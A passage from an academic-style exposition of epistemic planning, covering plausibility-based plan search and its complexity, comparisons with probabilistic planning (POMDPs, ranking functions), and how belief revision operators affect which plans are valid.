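3. Split that model into its information cells and add an or-node for each.

As the tree grows, the algorithm marks nodes as solved. An or-node is solved if the goal holds throughout its cell or if at least one of its actions leads to a solved and-node. For an and-node, the condition depends on the standard:

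- **Strong:** all its children are solved.
- **Weak:** at least one child is solved.
- **Strong plausibility:** all its most plausible children are solved.
- **Weak plausibility:** at least one of its most plausible children is solved.

In the basement example without spare bulbs, the root has two actions. Going down at once leads to two cells, hurt and unharmed. The unharmed cell satisfies the goal but is not the most plausible one, so this action is solved only by the weak standard. Flicking the switch leads to a lit cell and a dark cell. From the lit cell, going down is certain to reach the goal, so that cell is solved by the strong standard. From the dark cell, her best plan is a weak one. The lit cell is more plausible, so flicking the switch is solved by the strong plausibility standard, and therefore the root is too.

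The algorithm then builds the plan from the solved nodes, working from the top down. At an or-node, it writes the action that leads to a solved and-node. At an and-node with several solved children, it writes a chain of "if" conditions. The condition for each child is a formula that is true in that child's cell and false in the other children's cells that differ from it. The algorithm writes "skip" where the goal already holds. For the basement, the result is "flick; go down; skip". No condition is needed after the flick because only the lit cell is solved by the required standard.

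Without a further rule, the tree could grow forever, since the agent can keep flicking the switch. The algorithm therefore does not expand an or-node if an or-node above it on the same branch satisfies exactly the same formulas. For example, if the light comes on after the first flick, a second flick turns it off. The resulting state differs from the initial one because the agent now knows that the bulb works. A third flick turns the light on again, and this state matches the one after the first flick, so the branch stops there. The algorithm also stops expanding a node, and everything below it, once it has solved that node.

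The search always terminates because there are only finitely many different information cells. When two worlds in a cell agree on every fact, the planner can drop the less plausible one, as in the debit-card example. With n basic facts, a cell therefore needs at most 2ⁿ worlds, or 32 for the five facts of the basement, and there are finitely many ways to choose and rank them. No branch can go on forever without repeating a state, and each node has finitely many children, so the tree is finite.

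The proof depends on what the language can express. In a single cell whose worlds alternate between heads and tails from most to least plausible, only the top heads world and the top tails world matter for knowledge and conditional belief, however long the series is. Andersen shows that the usual definition of safe belief makes it possible to count the alternations. There would then be infinitely many different states, and the proof would no longer work.

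The algorithm is *sound*, meaning that any plan it returns meets the chosen standard, and *complete*, meaning that it finds such a plan whenever one exists. The completeness proof first shows that no plan needs to begin with an "if". The agent starts in a single information cell, so she can already tell which branch she would take and can drop the other. This leaves a plan that begins with an action, and the tree contains that action. The same argument then applies to the rest of the plan in each cell the standard covers. The rule against repeated states does not affect completeness, because if a plan leads back to its starting state and reaches the goal from there, the agent can leave out the detour.

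### How much work the search takes

Every node solved by the strong standard is also solved by the strong plausibility standard. Therefore, if both searches expand the tree in the same order, the search for a strong plausibility plan never expands more nodes than the search for a strong plan. It can also skip the cells that the agent does not expect, which can save a great deal of work.

An example from Jensen shows how much smaller a search can be when it follows only expected outcomes. The example amounts to moving a counter to the end of a row of squares. Each action moves the counter one or two squares forward, except that it can move only one from the second-to-last square, and the agent sees where it lands. For a row of 42 squares, the full tree for a strong plan has 701,408,732 or-nodes, because the number grows like the Fibonacci sequence. If the agent always expects the counter to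 move one square, a search of only the expected outcomes follows a single branch with 42 or-nodes.

Most of the work in the large tree is repetition. There are only 42 different states, one for each square, but the algorithm compares a new state only with those above it on the same branch, so it does not detect duplicates on other branches. Jensen replaces the tree with a graph that contains each state only once, so the strong search also needs just 42 or-nodes.

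A path in such a graph can return to an earlier state, so the planner must rule out plans that could loop without reaching the goal. Jensen's procedure therefore works backwards from the states where the goal holds. It marks those states, then repeatedly marks every state with an action whose outcomes are all already marked, until it can mark no more. A strong plan exists exactly when the initial state is marked.

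Even with this improvement, deciding whether a single agent has a strong plan is very hard in the worst case. Jensen proved that this problem is complete for doubly exponential time. This means that a program can always solve it in time that grows like 2 to the power of an exponential function of the problem's size, and that it is as hard as any other problem solvable within this limit.

The upper limit comes from counting states. Without a plausibility ordering, an information cell is a set of possible combinations of facts. With n facts there are 2ⁿ combinations and 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of them. The five facts of the basement give about 4.3 billion sets.

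To prove the lower limit, Jensen builds planning problems that imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each world in a cell represents one square of the machine's tape, so a few facts can describe an exponentially long tape. The machine is *alternating*, which means that at some steps one successful continuation is enough, while at others all of them must succeed. The agent's choice of action corresponds to the first kind of step, and the environment's choice of outcome to the second.

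The problem becomes easier if the agent always knows all the facts, or if each action has only one outcome as far as she can tell:

| Can an action have several outcomes that the agent can tell apart? | Can she be unsure of the facts? | Deciding whether a strong plan exists is complete for |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Polynomial space |
| Yes | No | Exponential time |
| No | Yes | Exponential space |
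| Yes | Yes | Doubly exponential time |

(The result in the first row assumes that the formulas in the actions and the goal do not mention actions.) These classes match earlier results for conventional planners that do not use epistemic logic, so for a single agent, describing states and actions in terms of knowledge does not put the problem in a harder class.

A plausibility ordering cannot make planning easier in the worst case. If an agent finds all worlds and all events equally plausible, every information cell is a most plausible one, so her strong plausibility plans are exactly her strong plans. A method that always found strong plausibility plans quickly would therefore find strong plans just as quickly, which Jensen's result rules out. How much effort the ordering saves depends on how often the agent has a definite expectation about what she will observe.

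## What a plausibility ordering leaves out when plans are compared

A planner that accepts strong plausibility plans may ignore unexpected outcomes that the agent would notice, even if they are quite likely when taken together or one of them would be a disaster. The planner cannot detect these risks from the ordering, which does not represent how probable the outcomes are or how bad they would be.

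### Small risks that add up

Suppose a lawyer must deliver ten contracts to ten clients by Friday, and the deal fails if even one goes missing. She plans to post them one after another. Each arrives with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and she will see whether it arrived. At every step, the contract's arrival is the most plausible outcome, so this is a strong plausibility plan. The probability that all ten arrive is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. She could instead hire a courier who delivers all ten in one round and finishes on time with probability 0.8. That is also a strong plausibility plan, and the plausibility ordering gives her no reason to prefer it.

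The ordering correctly puts first the world in which everything arrives, which is the most probable of the 1,024 possible combinations of arrivals and losses. Next come the ten combinations in which exactly one contract is lost. Each has a probability of only about 0.04, but together they reach 0.39, so she is more likely to lose exactly one contract than none. A plausibility model doesn't capture this because it compares worlds one at a time without adding them up.

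Andersen and his co-authors expect their agent to replan after a surprise, which answers part of this objection. If the lawyer learns on Tuesday that a contract is missing, she can send another copy. Her chance of closing the deal is then higher than 0.35, which is only the chance that she never has to replan. If she learns of the loss on Friday evening, replanning does not help.

Multiplying the ten probabilities is correct only if the losses are independent. If the only danger is a postal strike that would stop all ten contracts, they all arrive with probability 0.9. *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic* (2026) gives an example in which the uncertainty is about the actions themselves. Anne has studied two computer programs and is 60% certain of what each one does. The probability that she is right about both is 0.36 if the two judgements are independent, but otherwise it could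 be anything from 0.2 to 0.6. To calculate the risk of a long plan, an agent therefore needs to know how the steps depend on each other as well as how reliable each one is.

### The lottery and the preface

Philosophers have faced the same difficulty when asking how probable a statement must be before it is rational to believe it. The simplest answer, often attributed to John Locke, is to believe any statement whose probability is above some threshold, such as 0.99. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* identifies two drawbacks of this rule. Someone who follows it may believe each of two statements without believing that both are true, and their beliefs may be inconsistent.

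In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Each ticket loses with probability 0.999, so if we believe whatever is highly probable, we believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket wins, but we know that one will. In David Makinson's preface paradox, an author believes every statement in her book and also reasonably believes that the book contains a mistake.

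The lawyer is in the same position as the author. With a threshold of 0.85, she believes of each individual contract that it will arrive, but she does not believe that all ten will. In a plausibility model she does believe that all ten will arrive, because if several claims each hold in all the most plausible worlds, their conjunction holds in those worlds too. Planners rely on this property. If the tenth step of a plan needs the results of the first nine, the planner has to combine nine beliefs into one. But the combined belief can become improbable as the plan grows longer.

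Hannes Leitgeb proposed a stricter condition that lets an agent combine its beliefs safely. *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* defines a statement X as *P-stable* for a threshold r if P(X | Y) > r for every Y that is compatible with X and has a positive probability. This means X must stay probable unless the agent learns something that rules it out. In the lottery, if the agent learns that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 has won, the probability that ticket 1 loses falls to ½. With a threshold of ½, the belief that ticket 1 will lose is therefore not stable, and the agent should not have held it. Mierzewski (2018) describes this condition as a formal solution to the lottery paradox.

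It gives the lawyer very little to plan with. When r is ½, a set of combinations with a total probability below 1 is stable only if each member is more probable than everything outside the set put together. The smallest stable set leaves out only the combination in which all ten contracts are lost, so she may believe that at least one contract will arrive, and nothing stronger. Hans Rott had criticised Leitgeb's condition as too sceptical. Douven and Rott report that he supported this criticism by calculating how often a randomly chosen probability distribution would yield an informative set of beliefs. A similar theory by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly yielded one much more often.

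### When a surprise is costly

Now suppose the lawyer has a single signed original to send. Registered post and a motorcycle courier would both probably deliver it on time. If something goes wrong, the original will arrive a day late by post but will be lost for good by courier. Both options are strong plausibility plans. Adding "and the original is not lost" to the goal doesn't change this, because she does not expect to lose it either way.

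A planner can handle this case by requiring a strong plan for keeping the original safe but only a strong plausibility plan for delivering it on time, which rules out the courier. This method fails when every available plan carries some risk of serious harm. The planner then has to weigh how likely the harm is against how severe it would be, which requires numerical values for both.

The usual framework for planning with such numbers is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which came from operations research. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six components:

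- **S**, a set of states of the world.
- **A**, a set of actions.
- **T(s, a, s′)**, the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′.
- **R(s, a)**, the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.
- **Ω**, a set of observations.
- **O(s′, a, o)**, the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′.

The agent does not see the state. It keeps a belief state b, which gives each state a probability b(s), and chooses its actions to maximise the total reward it can expect, usually counting later rewards for less. After taking action a and observing o, it applies Bayes' rule:

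b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b).

The sum gives the probability that the action led to each state, the factor O gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the tiger problem of Kaelbling and her co-authors, an agent stands before two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a reward. Opening the right door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door costs 100. The agent can also listen, which costs 1 point and indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. At first both sides have probability 0.5. If the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left, the probability that it is there becomes

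(0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

The agent now believes that the reward is behind the right-hand door. Opening that door is still a bad idea, because its expected value is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, while listening again loses only 1.

| What the agent has heard | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | −45 |
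| The tiger on the left, once | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| The tiger on the left, twice | 0.97 | +6.7 |

With one action left, listening is best whenever the probability that the tiger is on the left is between 0.10 and 0.90. With no limit on the number of steps, the best policy is to listen until one side has two more reports than the other. If listening is correct only 65% of the time, the agent should listen until one side has five more.

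A plausibility planner correctly listens before opening a door. Opening a door at once is only a weak plausibility plan, because the tiger is equally plausible on either side, whereas listening once and then opening the door where the tiger was not heard is a strong plausibility plan. But this criterion gives no reason to listen a second time. The planner would accept the same plan if opening the tiger's door lost 10 points, in which case opening after one report would be sensible, with an expected value of 7. A planner that required a strong plan would never open a door, because no number of reports makes the agent certain.

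Plans can also include tests on degrees of belief. *A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2025) studies programs with such tests. In its example, a robot on a line is looking for coffee at position 2. As long as its degree of belief that it has arrived is below 1, it either moves east or checks for coffee. A move covers one or two units with equal probability. The robot is certain that it starts at 0, so after one move it assigns probability ½ to each of positions 1 and 2. If its accurate sensor then detects coffee, it becomes certain that it is at 2.

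A designer might want to know whether the robot will *almost certainly* become *certain* that it has found the coffee. The first probability concerns the actual world and the second concerns the robot's beliefs, so neither can replace the other. Plan success and plan validity differ in much the same way. The robot's program fails this test because it allows the robot to stand at position 0 and check for coffee forever. No procedure can verify every such program, but Liu and Lakemeyer identify a restricted class that can be verified.

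Their example also shows where probabilities can do worse than a plausibility ordering. Suppose the robot is certain that it starts at 0 but really starts at −1, moves one unit at a time and checks for coffee after each move. After two moves without coffee, it is certain that it is at 3. The third move takes it to the coffee, and the sensor gives a reading that the robot considers impossible. Updating by Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero. With a plausibility ordering, the robot could have kept the other starting positions as less plausible worlds and turned to them after the unexpected reading. To allow this with probabilities, the designer has to give each of those positions some small probability in advance.

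### Between orderings and probabilities

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions add some numerical information to an ordering, but less than probabilities would. A ranking function gives each world a degree of surprise, which is 0 for an unsurprising world, a higher whole number for a more surprising one, and ∞ for an impossible one. The rank of a set of worlds is the lowest rank in it, and the agent believes a statement if its negation has a rank above 0.

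Let each lost contract have rank 1, and let the ranks of independent losses add up. Losing only the last contract has rank 1, and losing all the others has rank 9. The action-priority update wrongly reverses this order because it compares the latest events first. It makes the world in which only the last contract arrives more plausible than the world in which only the last is lost, although the first world is about 43 million times less probable. The planner never uses this comparison while everything goes as expected, but the lawyer may need it to work out what went wrong.

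Ranks also let a planner treat grave harms more strictly than minor ones. It could accept a late delivery of rank 1 but require any irreversible loss to have rank 3 or more. However, ranks do not account for accumulated risk. If losing each contract has rank 1, then "at least one contract is lost" also has rank 1, whether there are ten contracts or ten thousand, because the function takes the lowest rank instead of adding probabilities. This is a good approximation if each loss is so improbable that losing even one contract remains unlikely. It is a poor one for ten contracts that each have a 0.1 probability of being lost.

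Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, define a framework that covers all these methods. A *plausibility measure* gives each set of worlds a value, and the values need only be partially ordered. The only substantial requirement is that a set be at least as plausible as any of its subsets. Probabilities, ranking functions and preference orderings all fit this definition. The agent believes a statement if it knows the statement is more plausible than its negation.

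This often amounts to truth in the most plausible worlds, but not always, as the lawyer's case shows. If a set of worlds is as plausible as its most plausible member, "all ten arrive" is more plausible than "at least one is lost", so she believes that all ten will arrive. If plausibility is probability, the two have probabilities 0.35 and 0.65, so she believes that at least one will be lost. The framework lets us state the disagreement exactly, but the designer still has to choose a measure.

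### How far the case for orderings holds

The reply that the agent has no source for the probabilities is good when a situation is new, and even better for long plans, where the agent would also need to know how the steps depend on each other. But a decision often requires much less than an exact probability. At the tiger's doors, the agent only has to judge whether the chance of meeting the tiger is above or below one in ten. A lawyer who cannot say whether her post is 85% or 95% reliable can still see that relying on ten letters is riskier than relying on one.

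The second reply is that planning with orderings takes less computation. Bulling and Jamroga (2007), in *Agents, Beliefs, and Plausible Behavior in a Temporal Setting*, argue that people have to restrict their attention to plausible courses of events because there are too many possible ones. Someone planning a factory in Britain may allow for the death of the main contractor, but does not consider a meteorite destroying England. In a probabilistic model, the meteorite would hardly affect the decision, but the planner would still have to process it. Maris, Sumic and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction à la planification*, note that POMDP planning is undecidable when the number of steps has no fixed limit, while its counterpart without probabilities is decidable because there are only finitely many sets of states.

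These difficulties come from planning for every possibility. A planner can calculate that the lawyer's plan has a 35% chance of going smoothly just by multiplying ten probabilities along the branch it has already found. Bulling and Jamroga also make an exception for decisions in which the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious, and say that people then consider more possibilities, though not all of them.

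An example in Pollock's *Against Optimality* illustrates how a planner can use probabilities without solving a full POMDP. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes an arm try to remove the block, which earns $100 if it succeeds. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy, and the arm lifts a greasy block only one time in ten but never fails with a clean one. The agent has 300 turns and can pay $1 between turns to look at the table. As a POMDP, the problem has more than 10⁷⁴⁴ reachable belief states. Pollock reports that everyone he asked quickly found the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look. A first press gains $53 on average. A block that is still there after a press must be greasy, so a second press gains only $8 on average. People solve the problem with probabilities and values, but they consider only a few of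 the possible situations.

The third reply is that people plan for the outcomes they expect. Andersen and colleagues say this covers many cases of everyday planning, and Bulling and Jamroga also believe people often reason this way. Neither paper tests the claim. It is plausible for errands, where a surprise does little harm and one can try again. But people also plan for things they do not expect to happen, as when they buy insurance or check that the gas is off.

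Pollock's main argument is against the idea that a planner should look for the plan with the highest expected value. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and delivering it to the first has the higher expected value. "Deliver it to the second office, then recharge the battery" is worth more than either delivery alone. "Deliver it to the first office, then recharge" is better still, and the robot can keep adding useful errands indefinitely. Nearly every plan has a better competitor, so a robot that accepted only the best plan would accept none. Comparing only plans that cover the rest of the robot's existence would end this regress, but nobody could compute such a plan. With just 300 yes-or-no features, it would have to cover 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰.

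Pollock proposes instead that an agent keep a *master plan*, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out, and make any change that raises the expected value of the whole. Suppose the lawyer's deal is worth $1,000 and either way of sending the contracts costs $100. Posting them has an expected value of about $250, so she may adopt that plan if she has thought of nothing better. If she then thinks of using a courier, which has an expected value of $700, she should switch. This differs from Herbert Simon's *satisficing*, in which an agent accepts any plan above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of $200, she would have no reason to switch from posting.

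By this argument, plausibility planners can't be faulted for failing to produce the best possible plans, since no planner can do so in a complex world. They still need to compare the plans they have found. Pollock compares plans using probabilities and values. By his rule the lawyer should choose the courier, but the plausibility ordering leaves her two plans tied.

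## How revision operators change which plans are valid

An office assistant has to fetch a parcel. It is in room A on the ground floor or in room B upstairs, and the lift either works or is broken. She ranks the four possible worlds as follows, from most to least plausible:

A-works < B-works < A-broken < B-broken

Suppose an agent believes that the parcel is in room A and that the lift works. A colleague tells her that the parcel is in room B, and she then sees that the lift is broken. She can still reach both rooms by the stairs. Which room she should try first depends on her *revision operator*, the rule by which she changed her plausibility ordering when she heard her colleague.

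### What the AGM postulates settle

The AGM model consists of eight conditions, or postulates, on how an agent responds to a single message p. In the table below, K is the set of everything the agent believes, K∗p is the set of its beliefs after revising by p, and K + p contains whatever follows from K and p together. The postulates have the names Thielscher and Son use.

| Postulate | Condition | Meaning |
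|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗p contains all its logical consequences | The agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs |
| Success | p ∈ K∗p | It believes the message |
| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K + p | It adopts nothing that doesn't follow from its old beliefs and the message |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K + p | If the message doesn't contradict its beliefs, it keeps them all |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K∗p | A message that could be true never makes it contradict itself |
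| Extensionality | If p and q are equivalent, revising by either has the same result | The wording makes no difference |
| Superexpansion | K∗(p ∧ q) ⊆ K∗p + q | Learning p and q together gives it no beliefs beyond those it gets by learning p and then adding q |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K∗p, then K∗p + q ⊆ K∗(p ∧ q) | If q is compatible with its beliefs after learning p, learning both together gives it all those beliefs |

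Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* points out that the model is meant for facts that do not change over time. The parcel therefore has to stay where it is while the assistant looks for it.

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon showed in 1991 that an operator satisfies the postulates exactly when, after revising by p, the agent believes whatever holds in all the most plausible p-worlds, as Booth and Meyer (2011) summarise in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*. The assistant's most plausible world with the parcel in room B is B-works, so under every AGM operator she believes after her colleague's message that the parcel is in room B and that the lift works. The postulates don't determine how she ranks the other three worlds, and she needs that ranking as soon as she sees the lift.

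### Four operators

- **Hard update** removes every world in which the message is false and keeps the order of the rest.
- **Lexicographic revision** moves all the worlds in which the message is true above all the others, and keeps the old order within each group.
- **Natural revision** moves only the *most plausible* worlds in which the message is true to the top, and changes nothing else.
- **Restrained revision** does the same as natural revision, but also breaks ties among the remaining worlds in favour of the message.

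According to *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021), restrained revision is equivalent to breaking the ties first and then applying natural revision.

The assistant sees the lift herself, so we can treat her observation as hard information in every case. The results are:

| Operator | Ordering after "room B" | Ordering after she sees the broken lift | Where she believes the parcel is |
|---|---|---|---|
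| Hard update | B-works < B-broken | B-broken | Room B |
| Lexicographic | B-works < B-broken < A-works < A-broken | B-broken < A-broken | Room B |
| Natural | B-works < A-works < A-broken < B-broken | A-broken < B-broken | Room A |
| Restrained | B-works < A-works < A-broken < B-broken | A-broken < B-broken | Room A |

All four operators agree after the first message and disagree after the second.

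A planner that uses the action-priority update for soft announcements is already using lexicographic revision. As in the father's telephone call, the speaker is either right (event t, with precondition p) or mistaken (event f, with precondition ¬p), and t < f. The events decide first, which puts every p-world above every other world, and the worlds within each group keep their old order. For the colleague's message, the result is

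(B-works, t) < (B-broken, t) < (A-works, f) < (A-broken, f),

which is the lexicographic ordering in the table.

The action-priority rule yields natural revision if we change only the preconditions of t and f. *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth* (Baltag and Smets, 2011) describes natural revision as accepting that the actual world is one of the *most plausible* p-worlds. We make this the precondition of t and its negation the precondition of f. The assistant then treats the message "room B" as if her colleague had said "room B, and the lift works". When she sees that the lift is broken, she has to reject this longer message, and her old preference for room A returns.

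### What the assistant should do next

Let "try room A" mean going to room A and taking the parcel if it is there, and likewise for room B. She will see whether she has the parcel, so success and failure lie in separate information cells. Once she has seen the lift, the highest standard that each plan meets is:

| Operator | Try room A | Try room B | Try room B, then room A if she has no parcel |
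|---|---|---|---|
| Hard update | None | Strong | Strong |
| Lexicographic | Weak | Strong plausibility | Strong |
| Natural or restrained | Strong plausibility | Weak | Strong |

Suppose she is in a hurry and picks a plan that involves only one room and is at least a strong plausibility plan. If the parcel is in room B, she succeeds with hard update or lexicographic revision and fails with natural or restrained revision. If it is in room A, she succeeds with natural or restrained revision and fails with hard update or lexicographic revision.

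She can recover from a failed trip if she used one of the three operators that only reorder worlds. With lexicographic revision, she finds room B empty, removes B-broken, and plans again from A-broken. With natural or restrained revision, she can likewise try room B after room A fails. A hard update leaves her with only B-broken, so when she finds room B empty, she has no model from which to plan. The trip to room B met the highest standard under hard update only because the update had deleted the world in which the trip would fail.

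### How each kind of change affects each kind of plan

The plan that covers both rooms is strong under all three operators that reorder worlds. The formulas for strong and weak plans depend on which worlds are possible and which of them the agent can tell apart, but not on how plausible they are. Reordering therefore cannot change which plans are strong or weak, as long as the goal, the actions' preconditions and effects, and the branch tests do not mention beliefs. If any of them does, reordering can change which plans are strong or weak. For example, if the assistant's goal is merely to *believe* that the parcel is in room B, doing nothing is a strong plan after her colleague's message but not before it.

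Hard information, which removes worlds, can affect both kinds of plan. However, as long as at least one world is left, it cannot invalidate a strong plan that has no branches and whose goal, preconditions and effects concern only plain facts, such as "try room A, then try room B". Every step of such a plan is possible and the plan reaches the goal from every world the agent considers, so the same is true of the worlds that remain.

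Learning something true can invalidate a strong plan that has branches. Suppose the assistant's plan is "If the parcel is in room B, go home, otherwise try both rooms." The choice of branch depends on what she *knows*, so she takes the second branch while she does not know where the parcel is, and the plan is strong even though its first branch is useless. If she then learns for certain that the parcel is in room B, the plan is certain to fail, because she takes the first branch and goes home without the parcel.

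A designer can avoid this by using only tests whose answer the agent will always know when it reaches them, such as whether it is holding the parcel. Removing worlds does not change the answer to such a test.

An agent adds worlds when it readmits possibilities it had excluded or thinks of new ones. If the assistant realises that the parcel could also be in the post room, trying rooms A and B is no longer a strong plan. A strong plan stays strong only if it also works in the added worlds. Adding worlds cannot make a plan without branches strong if it was not strong already, because a plan that works in the larger set of worlds also works in the smaller one.

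Removing worlds can make a weak plan valid or invalid, and so can adding them. "Try room A" stops being a weak plan once the assistant removes every world in which the parcel is there, and it becomes one again if she readmits such a world. "Take the parcel from room B" requires the parcel to be in room B, so it is not applicable while she considers room A possible. Removing the worlds in which the parcel is in room A makes this plan valid, and adding them back makes it invalid.

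The following table assumes that goals, preconditions, effects and tests concern only plain facts.

| Plan | Reordering worlds | Removing worlds | Adding worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, without branches | No change | Can become valid | Can become invalid |
| Strong, with branches | No change | Either | Either |
| Weak | No change | Either | Either |
| Strong plausibility | Either | Either | Either |
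| Weak plausibility | Either | Either | Either |

Plausibility plans can become valid or invalid in every case because any of these changes can put a different world on top.

If the assistant insists on strong plans, she need not choose between lexicographic, natural and restrained revision. The choice also makes no difference if she will not see the outcome, as with the coin shuffled under the cup. For example, if each room contains a sealed box and she has to post the box containing the parcel, still sealed, only hard information can make posting the box from room B a valid plan.

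### Whether further postulates can decide

In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates for repeated revision. Booth and Meyer, and independently Yi Jin and Michael Thielscher, later proposed a stronger one, Independence. All five concern an agent that learns p and then q:

| Postulate | Condition on beliefs | Condition on the ordering |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If q implies p, having learned p first makes no difference to the final beliefs | The order among p-worlds stays the same |
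| DP2 | If q contradicts p, having learned p first makes no difference to the final beliefs | The order among the other worlds stays the same |
| DP3 | If the agent would believe p after learning q alone, it believes p after learning both | A p-world that was more plausible than another world remains so |
| DP4 | If the agent would not reject p after learning q alone, it does not reject p after learning both | A p-world that was at least as plausible as another world remains so |
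| Independence | If the agent would not reject p after learning q alone, it *believes* p after learning both | A p-world that was at least as plausible as another world becomes strictly more plausible |

("Another world" here means one in which p is false.)

Repeated hard updates can violate the Consistency postulate, because a message that contradicts an earlier one leaves no worlds. Natural revision satisfies DP1 to DP4 but not Independence. Booth and Meyer illustrate this with an example from Darwiche and Pearl. We see a strange animal and take it for a bird. As it comes closer, we see that it is red. An expert then tells us that it is not a bird. With natural revision we stop believing that it is red, although what the expert told us had nothing to do with its colour.

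The same thing happens to the assistant if she starts by ranking A-broken and B-broken equally. After she gets her colleague's message and sees the broken lift, natural revision leaves her with no opinion about the room, so trying room B is only a weak plausibility plan. Restrained revision breaks the tie in favour of the message, so trying room B is a strong plausibility plan, as it is with lexicographic revision.

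Restrained and lexicographic revision both satisfy all five postulates, so the postulates cannot be used to choose between them. None of the five applies to the original example. A broken lift neither implies nor contradicts that the parcel is in room B, so DP1 and DP2 do not apply. The other three apply only when the second message alone would lead the agent to believe the first, or at least not to reject it. Here, the assistant would have believed that the parcel was in room A if she had seen only the broken lift.

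Booth and Meyer propose another postulate, D, that decides the matter. They say that two messages *counteract* if either of them alone would lead the agent to reject the other. "Room B" and "the lift is broken" counteract because if the assistant hears only about the room, she believes that the lift works, and if she hears only about the lift, she believes that the room is A. Under D, an agent that receives two counteracting messages must reject the first when the second arrives. Restrained revision is the only operator that satisfies D as well as the AGM postulates, DP1, DP2 and Independence. Lexicographic revision gives up the first message only if the second logically contradicts it.

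Darwiche and Pearl had considered this condition and rejected it because of the following case. We believe that either John or Mary committed a murder, but not both. We receive persuasive evidence against John, and then against Mary. Under D we must conclude that Mary did it and John did not, whereas Darwiche and Pearl think we should suspect both.

Booth and Meyer reply with a case in which D gives the better answer. Visitors to a wildlife park see a red creature in the distance. A man who knows the area tells them that if it is red, it is a bird. When it comes closer, they see that it is not a bird. With lexicographic revision they must conclude that it was not red, whereas with restrained revision they keep believing that it was red and give up the man's rule.

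In both cases, the initial belief is compatible with each message separately but not with both together, so the agent has to give up one of the three. Lexicographic revision gives up the initial belief, and restrained revision gives up the first message. Our intuitions about the cases differ because the visitors saw the creature's colour, while we only assumed that there was a single murderer. A plausibility ordering does not record where a belief came from, so no rule that uses only the ordering and the messages can account for this difference. Booth and Meyer therefore call for a principled way to choose the operator to suit the context.

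### What the message rests on

*Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* (Liberatore, 2023) argues that an agent using natural revision believes a message only in the current conditions, which is right in some cases and wrong in others. *Iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2025) gives an example of each. A hunter believes that a bird is red because a postman saw a red bird in a thicket. If there turns out to be no bird in the thicket, the hunter no longer has a reason to believe the bird is red. A zoologist who has read that red birds have settled in the area can go on believing it, whatever the postman saw.

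The assistant's colleague uses the same words whether he has just seen the parcel in room B or only inferred that it is there. If he saw it, the broken lift has no bearing on his report, and the assistant should keep believing it, as she does under lexicographic revision. If he only reasoned that the porter takes parcels upstairs whenever the lift works, the broken lift removes the basis for his statement, and she should return to her earlier belief that the parcel is in room A, as she does under natural and restrained revision.

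A designer can handle this difference without changing the operator. The colleague who reasoned from the porter's habits has really told her "*if the lift works*, the parcel is in room B". Lexicographic revision by this conditional moves only A-works to the bottom:

B-works < A-broken < B-broken < A-works

She now believes the parcel is in room B, and when she sees the broken lift, she goes back to room A. The planner can therefore keep the action-priority rule, as long as someone has worked out which conditions the message depends on and written those conditions into the preconditions.

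Baltag and Smets match the operators to how much the agent trusts the speaker. Hard update suits an infallible source, lexicographic revision a highly trusted but fallible one, and natural revision one the agent barely trusts, such as a rumour. On this view, the assistant should give up a rumour about room B at the next surprise but keep a report from someone reliable. This guide is reasonable, but it does not cover the thoroughly reliable colleague who drew his conclusion from the lift.

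The main argument for natural revision is that it accepts the message while changing the ordering as little as possible, and so preserves as many conditional beliefs as it can. Its drawback is that later messages can easily overturn new beliefs. Booth and Meyer quote Hans Rott's complaint that the last message but one is "treated with utter disrespect". Among the operators that satisfy Independence, restrained revision changes the ordering the least and lexicographic revision changes it the most.

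These three operators also share a limitation. Liberatore (2025) examines which orderings an operator can reach, in addition to the rules it obeys. Lexicographic revision can turn complete ignorance into any ordering, given a suitable series of messages, but it can never make two worlds equally plausible once one ranks above the other. It follows from their definitions that natural and restrained revision can't either. If two equally reliable colleagues contradict each other about the room, the assistant should arguably have no opinion. Instead she believes whoever spoke last, as with the post office employees, so the order in which she met them determines which plan is valid.

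### Whether repeated revision reaches the truth

Operators can also be compared by whether an agent that keeps revising will eventually arrive at the truth. In *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019) consider an agent that receives an endless stream of true observations, which eventually includes every observable fact that holds. The agent *identifies* the actual world if, from some point on, that world alone is the most plausible. A method is *universal* if, given a suitable initial ordering, it identifies the actual world whenever some method would do so no matter which possible world is actual.

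They proved that hard update and lexicographic revision are universal and that natural revision is not. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016) shows more generally that hard update can solve every solvable problem of learning from observations, of which identifying the actual world is a special case.

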